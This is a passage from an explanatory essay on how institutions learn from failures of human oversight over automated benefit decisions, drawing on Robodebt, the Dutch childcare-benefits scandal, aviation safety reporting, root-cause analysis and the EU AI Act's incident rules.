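With the cap, nobody has a financial reason to run the test, although it would cost a quarter of the harm it would be expected to prevent. The offices could in theory solve this by each paying the provider €5,000 to run it, but they would have to know about the risk, find one another and agree. A small council buying standard software may have no chance to negotiate.

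Developers can also fairly object that they don't control how a deployer uses their product. A provider can't prevent an office from giving its reviewers 90 seconds per file. The Taskforce's final statement reflects this. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026), it concludes that developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for downstream harms they couldn't foresee, while professionals may be liable for using AI negligently. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes the statement as largely unchanged from the draft.

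The Taskforce expects existing English law to be adequate for new kinds of AI harm, whereas the Committee wants new legislation. They disagree less than it seems, because the Taskforce is describing how courts would apply the law and the Committee is saying what the law should achieve. For example, a court can settle who pays under a contract and still leave the risk with the party least able to reduce it.

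The Committee's proposal would require everyone in the supply chain to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, rather than move all liability to developers. Each party's duties would depend on its role and the gravity of the risk. In the benefits office, the provider would be responsible for how the software counts wages, and the office for its reviewers' workload. That division seems right, but it would need detailed rules for faults that both parties contribute to, such as a software rule that works only if reviewers have time to check it.

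A second committee has since reached a similar view. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, lists inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, and suggests that developers may need a statutory duty to prevent harm. The government's reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November. It had not appeared by 1 December, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

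Until the law changes, a deployer's best protection is its contract with the provider. The benefits office could refuse to cap liability for faults that only the provider can test for, and require the provider to report any fault another customer finds. It could also promise its reviewers that it won't pass a claim on to them unless they were reckless.

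## How institutions learn from oversight breakdowns

An oversight breakdown is a harmful decision that human review should have prevented but didn't. An institution learns from one if it changes its rules, software or staffing so that the same failure becomes less likely. An office could settle who pays for a faulty income rule, discipline or dismiss a reviewer, apologise and publish a long report without making any such change. It could then stop the same woman's payment next January, or that of another claimant whose wages arrive late.

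### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt is the popular name for the system that Australia used from 2015 to 2019 to claim back welfare payments. The Department of Human Services paid the benefits, and the Department of Social Services looked after the policy and the law behind them. A Royal Commission later investigated the scheme. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes these steps:

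1. Software compared the income a person had declared each fortnight with the income that employers had reported to the tax office, often as one figure for the year.
2. If the two didn't match, a letter told the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period.
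4. If the average was too high for the benefit the person had received, the department demanded the difference and could add a 10% penalty.

By law, entitlement depended on what someone actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose, with simplified rules, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. A woman works from July to December and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, receives the full benefit from January to June, and correctly declares no income for those months. Her employer reports A$15,600 for the tax year, which runs from July to June, but doesn't report when she left.

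| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$1,200 | A$0 |
| What the software assumed | A$600 | A$600 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit the software thought she was due | Not claiming | A$250 |

The software calculates that she was overpaid A$3,250 over 13 fortnights. With the penalty, she owes A$3,575, although she did nothing wrong and received exactly what the law allowed. She could have triggered this by correctly confirming online that she had earned A$15,600.

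Income averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings. Austaxpolicy notes that it works particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, warned about the method in 2017. He recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he could hardly believe the government was using it.

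For years before Robodebt, Human Services had compared the same records and picked about 20,000 files a year that looked most likely to contain an overpayment. An officer checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years, about 14 times as many a year, and officials expected most cases to go through without an officer. They left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

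Recipients under suspicion had to account for earnings up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Officers used to do this work, and recipients had no power to demand records from an employer. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, published by Self Employed Australia, includes a whistle-blower's report that officers who still handled cases weren't allowed to check the system's results against evidence the person or employer had already supplied.

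### Seven chances to suspend it

Each of these warnings could have led the government to suspend averaging:

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with the law. | The proposal to Cabinet left out averaging and stated that no new law was necessary. |
| 2015 | In pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact, so most debts would rest on averages. | The department launched the full system in September 2016 without a proper evaluation. |
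| December 2016 to January 2017 | Newspapers, welfare groups and a whistle-blower described plainly wrong debts. | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics. |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether averaging was legal. | Officials misled the Ombudsman, whose report in April accepted that the debts were accurate. |
| From 2017 | Tribunal members ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. | The department corrected those cases and went on averaging. |
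| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice found averaging unlawful. | Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it. |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors gave similar advice about a woman who was suing. | The department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case. |

The government's most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, confirmed in September 2019 that averages alone couldn't establish a debt. The government stopped relying on them that November, five years after the first warning.

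January 2017 was probably the best chance to stop the scheme, because by then people could see the problem without legal training. The online system had already used averages to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through it. The total eventually reached about 433,000 people, so stopping the scheme then could have spared most of those it harmed.

The tribunal rulings are the clearest example of an institution correcting cases without learning from them. Each ruling helped one person, but the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other people couldn't cite them and the department could treat each one in isolation. The Royal Commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them, and it found that even then, any internal reviews had looked only at the particular case.

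Some of the remedies in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) fit these failures closely. The *Report* says the benefits agency should bring tribunal rulings that raise significant legal questions to senior officials, and the tribunal should publish them. It also says the agency should have draft legal advice finalised within three months of receiving it, or record why not. The benefits office could add a stricter rule that if a tribunal finds a method unlawful, the office must appeal or suspend the method within 28 days.

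A rule like that works when officials are careless or busy. In Robodebt, some officials were dishonest and already had the information they needed to stop. They would have ignored further reports from inside the department, so someone outside it needed access to the evidence and the power to halt the scheme.

### Refunds, inquiries and officials

The summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion at least. The government had collected about A$751 million of that from some 381,000 people, and in 2020 it promised to refund them and cancel the remaining debts. In 2021 the court approved a further A$112 million to settle a class action. About 254,000 of the 648,000 people in the action got no money. For about 202,000 of them, officials had worked out the debts from payslips, bank statements and similar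 evidence rather than averages. The government hadn't collected anything from the rest of the 254,000.

The judge called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. He thought a blunder was usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then obtained more than 958,000 documents, questioned 115 witnesses and found dishonesty and collusion. A settlement can compensate people quickly, but it ends the case before anyone has to explain what happened.

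The new evidence also helped the victims. Their lawyers appealed the old settlement, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, which the court approved on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports that about 125,000 people will share it, an average of A$3,800 each. People who want an individual assessment may have to wait until mid-2028 or later. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion (AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*), although the budget package that introduced it was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

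Holding officials to account took almost as long. In September 2024 the Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times between them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence (SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog*). It reversed that decision after an independent reconsideration and published its findings on 11 March 2026.

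The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names two officials who engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell, who intentionally misled Social Services while it prepared the proposal for Cabinet, and Serena Wilson, who intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who approved the idea and later became prime minister (SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*). The government then published the Royal Commission's sealed chapter on individuals (Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, 2026).

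None of these findings would prevent a second Robodebt, but a law parliament passed in February 2025 might help. Public servants and agency heads now have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman, and withholding reasonable assistance can be an offence (The New Daily's *Stronger watchdog powers to prevent robodebt repeat* (2025)). The law bars one of the seven responses in the table. It counts as learning, but it will protect people only if the Ombudsman asks the right questions.

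### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials reviewed many childcare benefit cases, but their review didn't prevent harm. From 2013, the Dutch Tax Administration used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for risk, and sent those with the highest scores to an official. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials weren't told why the model had scored someone as high-risk, so they couldn't check whether the score was justified.

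The rules for recovering money were harsh. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill, and if they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the Tax Administration could reclaim the whole year's benefit. Suppose a year of childcare cost €12,000, of which the benefit covered €10,000, and a mother could prove she had paid €1,800 of her €2,000 share. The Tax Administration would reclaim the full €10,000, whereas under a proportionate rule she might have had to repay €1,000. A careful reviewer who applied the rule correctly would still have ruined her. The country's highest administrative court accepted the rule for years, until it reversed its position in October 2019.

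Officials failed to act on warnings in this case too. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Tax Administration, advised that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors set the advice aside, and it became public only in 2020. The National Ombudsman also recommended compensation in August 2017. A parliamentary committee described an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

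In Australia, the opposition politician Bill Shorten (2021) cited that resignation as an example because no Australian minister had lost a job over Robodebt. But the resignation helped parents less than ending the all-or-nothing rule did. Mark Rutte, the prime minister who resigned, also led the next government, and in 2024 a second Dutch parliamentary inquiry warned that the same failures could happen again.

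The government aims to make a compensation offer to every parent entitled to extra damages by the end of 2027. Palmen, now the state secretary in charge of the recovery, told parliament in September 2026 that the government would miss this target at the present pace. The foundation that handles most claims closes about 300 a month and needs to close at least 675 (Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026)). Those figures imply roughly 10,000 outstanding claims, which would take until mid-2029 at 300 a month. The ministry's own online route can produce an offer in a month, but four in five parents choose the foundation, where they can tell their story (Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026)).

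Children have claims as well. Some went into care while their parents were in debt, and a promised re-examination of all those files isn't happening for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to a victim's children. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti have put parliamentary questions about the ruling to Palmen in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

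The recovery has also had its own breakdown. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each of them €30,000 or more, a total of at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and real victims waited longer as a result (Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026)). The ministry won't ask for the money back, which is surely right after what happened last time. But ignored warnings had also caused the damage that the recovery was meant to repair, so the institution hasn't learned very much.

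### Near misses and confidential reports

The benefits office can learn from problems much smaller than a scandal, including near misses, which are errors that would have done harm if nobody had noticed them. Suppose reviewers caught 48 of January's 60 late-wages errors before anyone lost money, and three of the 12 people who did lose money complained. If the office logs near misses as well as studying complaints, it has 51 cases to learn from instead of three.

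A useful log entry records the rule and version that produced the output, the figure the software used, the figure the evidence supports, and how the reviewer noticed the difference. Someone then has to group the entries by cause every week and assign each cause to a named person with a deadline.

Reviewers won't log their own mistakes if doing so gets them into trouble. American aviation has dealt with this problem for fifty years. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

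The aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could take away their licences, so NASA took over in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened and gives a name and phone number on a separate strip.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the person for details.
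3. They return the strip with a date stamp and remove anything that could identify the reporter.
4. They add the report to a public database, and alert whoever can remove the hazard.
5. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, the stamped strip can spare the reporter a penalty. The mistake must have been unintentional, and the report must have gone in within ten days. Crimes and accidents get no protection.

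A single benefits office with ten reviewers couldn't keep anyone who reported a problem anonymous. If 20 offices use the same software, they could share a reporting scheme run by an ombudsman. This would also let the other offices learn from one office's discovery, whereas United's discovery stayed within United.

Passengers land safely after a near miss in the air, but a person whose payment was wrongly stopped may still have no money when the reviewer who approved the stop reports it. The aviation model should therefore be changed so that the scheme passes the case number, without the reviewer's name, to a team that can restore the payment the same day.

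Reports don't measure how common an error is, because people choose what to report. Ten reports about late wages and two about lodgers don't show that late wages cause five times as many errors. The office still needs its random samples to estimate how often each error occurs.

### Root-cause analysis

Once the office knows about a fault, it can use root-cause analysis to decide what to change. Investigators set out the sequence of events, ask what made each one possible, and continue until they reach something the institution can alter. They then choose remedies and check later whether those worked. For the claimant with the late wages, it might go like this:

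| Question | Answer | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Why did her payment stop? | The software counted €1,800 for January. | Restore the payment. |
| Why did it count €1,800? | It assigns wages to the month of payment. | Assign them to the month she earned them. |
| Why did nobody find this before launch? | The test cases all had regular paydays. | Test with irregular earnings. |
| Why did the reviewer approve the stop? | The reviewer had 90 seconds and didn't open the payslips. | Allow more time, and show paydays on the first screen. |
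| Why did the fault last for months? | Reviewers fixed cases without recording the cause. | Log near misses by cause. |

An investigator who stopped at the fourth row and blamed the reviewer could recommend a training course and close the file. Hospitals, which have used root-cause analysis for decades, seem to do this often. A 2017 study by Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues of 302 root-cause analyses from an American medical centre found that training was the most common remedy, although it is one of the weakest, and that several types of event kept recurring.

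*The problem with root cause analysis*, a 2017 paper by Mohammad Farhad Peerally and colleagues, lists further weaknesses of the method. The name encourages people to look for a single cause when there are usually several. Managers can steer the findings. Investigators treat each incident separately, so they miss what the incidents have in common. Often nobody checks whether the remedy worked.

After a failure like Robodebt, it is more useful to ask which changes would each have prevented the harm than to look for a single root cause. People could blame income averaging, the pressure for savings, the missing legal advice or the misled Ombudsman, depending on their interests. Attaching legal advice to the Cabinet proposal might have been enough to prevent the harm, and so might an effective inquiry by the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission recommended both kinds of change.

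### Investigations with protected testimony

An office shouldn't investigate itself when the answer may embarrass its managers. In transport, independent bodies investigate serious accidents to prevent more of them, and leave blame to the courts. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. The Health and Care Act 2022 applied the idea to health care in England by creating an investigator that normally can't disclose what witnesses tell it. The High Court can order disclosure if the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations.

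Protecting testimony can make prosecution harder, as the anti-corruption commission's report on Robodebt shows. The public learned more about what happened, but nobody went to court for it. The commission didn't refer either official to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence, and key admissions made during its investigation can't be used in a criminal trial.

That bargain makes sense for honest mistakes, where a prosecution would achieve little, but it's harder to accept for deliberate deception. The Royal Commission instead compelled people to produce documents and live-streamed hearings that named those involved, which was probably the only way to expose officials who were hiding things. An internal analysis is enough for one wrongful stop. If a claimant loses her home, or the same fault has affected hundreds of people, the office should hand the investigation to someone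 outside. That investigator needs the power to demand documents if there are signs of concealed evidence.

### Finding everyone with the same fault

Fixing the rule protects future claimants but does nothing for earlier ones. Suppose the rule has been in force for three Januaries and wrongly proposed 60 stops in each. Reviewers caught 144 of the 180, which leaves 36 people who lost money, and most of them never complained. To find them, the office could:

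1. run the corrected rule over every stop since the old rule began;
2. send a reviewer each case where the answer changes, perhaps 200 in all, which would take 100 hours;
3. repay the people affected without waiting for them to apply, including those who no longer claim;
4. cancel anything that followed from the stop, such as a debt, a penalty or a fraud marker on the file;
5. write to each person and explain what went wrong.

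The two scandals show how much redress depends on records. Australia could link particular debts to averaging and refund most of the money within a few years. The Dutch government had to ask parents to come forward and then judge each history separately, which is slow and, according to NRC, led to a great many mistakes. Keeping a log that links each decision to the rule behind it takes very little work by comparison.

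### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate the incident, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform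 the provider first, and then the authorities.

The duty applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for those have been postponed to December 2027, so it will probably do little for claimants before then. Even then, it won't cover near misses, which aren't serious incidents because no harm resulted. It's uncertain whether one wrongly stopped payment would count as a breach of fundamental rights. A fixed rule about income may not count as AI, so a European Robodebt could fall outside the duty altogether. Article 73 also doesn't require anyone to tell the claimant about an incident.

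### Australia's unfinished reforms

The Royal Commission also suggested a legal framework for automation across government, with a clear route to review, plain explanations, and business rules open to independent experts. It also suggested a body to audit automated decisions. The government accepted both ideas at least in principle, but more than three years later neither the framework nor the body exists. The Attorney-General's Department was still consulting on a framework in September 2026 (Ky Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care*).

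Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, says that for most of a year, an algorithm determined older people's aged-care funding and no human could override it. After a revolt in the Senate, the government allowed overrides, but only in "clearly incorrect" cases. Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, and Sacher (2026) criticised a bill that would allow automated decisions in the national disability scheme with few safeguards.

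Kate Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, a private member's bill, on 7 September (Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026)). It would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, provide human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and offer a fast review. It would also create a public register under the Ombudsman. A study of 23 agencies had found that only four disclosed their use of automation on their websites (Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026)). The government is unlikely to support the bill.

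From 10 December 2026, organisations under the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their software uses, and what kinds of significant decisions it makes or substantially contributes to. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that the new rules cover even simple software, such as spreadsheets with formulas, and can apply when a person makes the final decision. The rules do not create a general right to human review.

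These rules wouldn't have stopped Robodebt. A compliant policy could have stated that software used tax records to identify overpayments, without mentioning averaging, because organisations generally don't have to reveal how an algorithm works. Chaney's bill would have given people a faster way to challenge a debt, but the department repeatedly lost such challenges and continued the scheme. An outside auditor with access to the business rules would have had the best chance of stopping it, because the flaw was visible in a single line. Australia has made the least progress on the recommendation for outside auditing.

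### Confidentiality and the claimant's right to know

Secrecy encourages reviewers and witnesses to be frank, as the FAA discovered when pilots wouldn't report to it. But the claimant who lost her flat needs the facts to appeal, to seek compensation or to stop wondering whether it was her fault. Secrecy also kept Robodebt going, because rulings went unpublished and legal advice stayed in draft. The Royal Commission's last recommendation would end the automatic confidentiality of Cabinet documents. It is the only recommendation without a number, and the government's count of 56 omits it (Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek, in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*).

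The office can avoid much of the conflict by separating the report of a fault from the facts about it. It can keep the reporter's identity and statement confidential. It should tell the claimant which figure the software used, why the figure was wrong, whether anyone opened her payslips, what she lost and how to claim it. It should also publish the fault, the number of people affected and the date of the repair. The office can get all of this from its own records, without a reviewer's confession.

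Sometimes a reviewer's admission is the only evidence that nobody properly checked a case. For example, the log may show that a reviewer opened a claimant's payslips, but the reviewer admits in a protected interview to clicking through them without reading. The claimant has a strong interest in knowing this. The office could tell her and compensate her on that basis, while barring itself from using the admission to discipline the reviewer. She may well guess who it was. The office will then lose a few reports because some reviewers will keep quiet, but that does not justify withholding her compensation.
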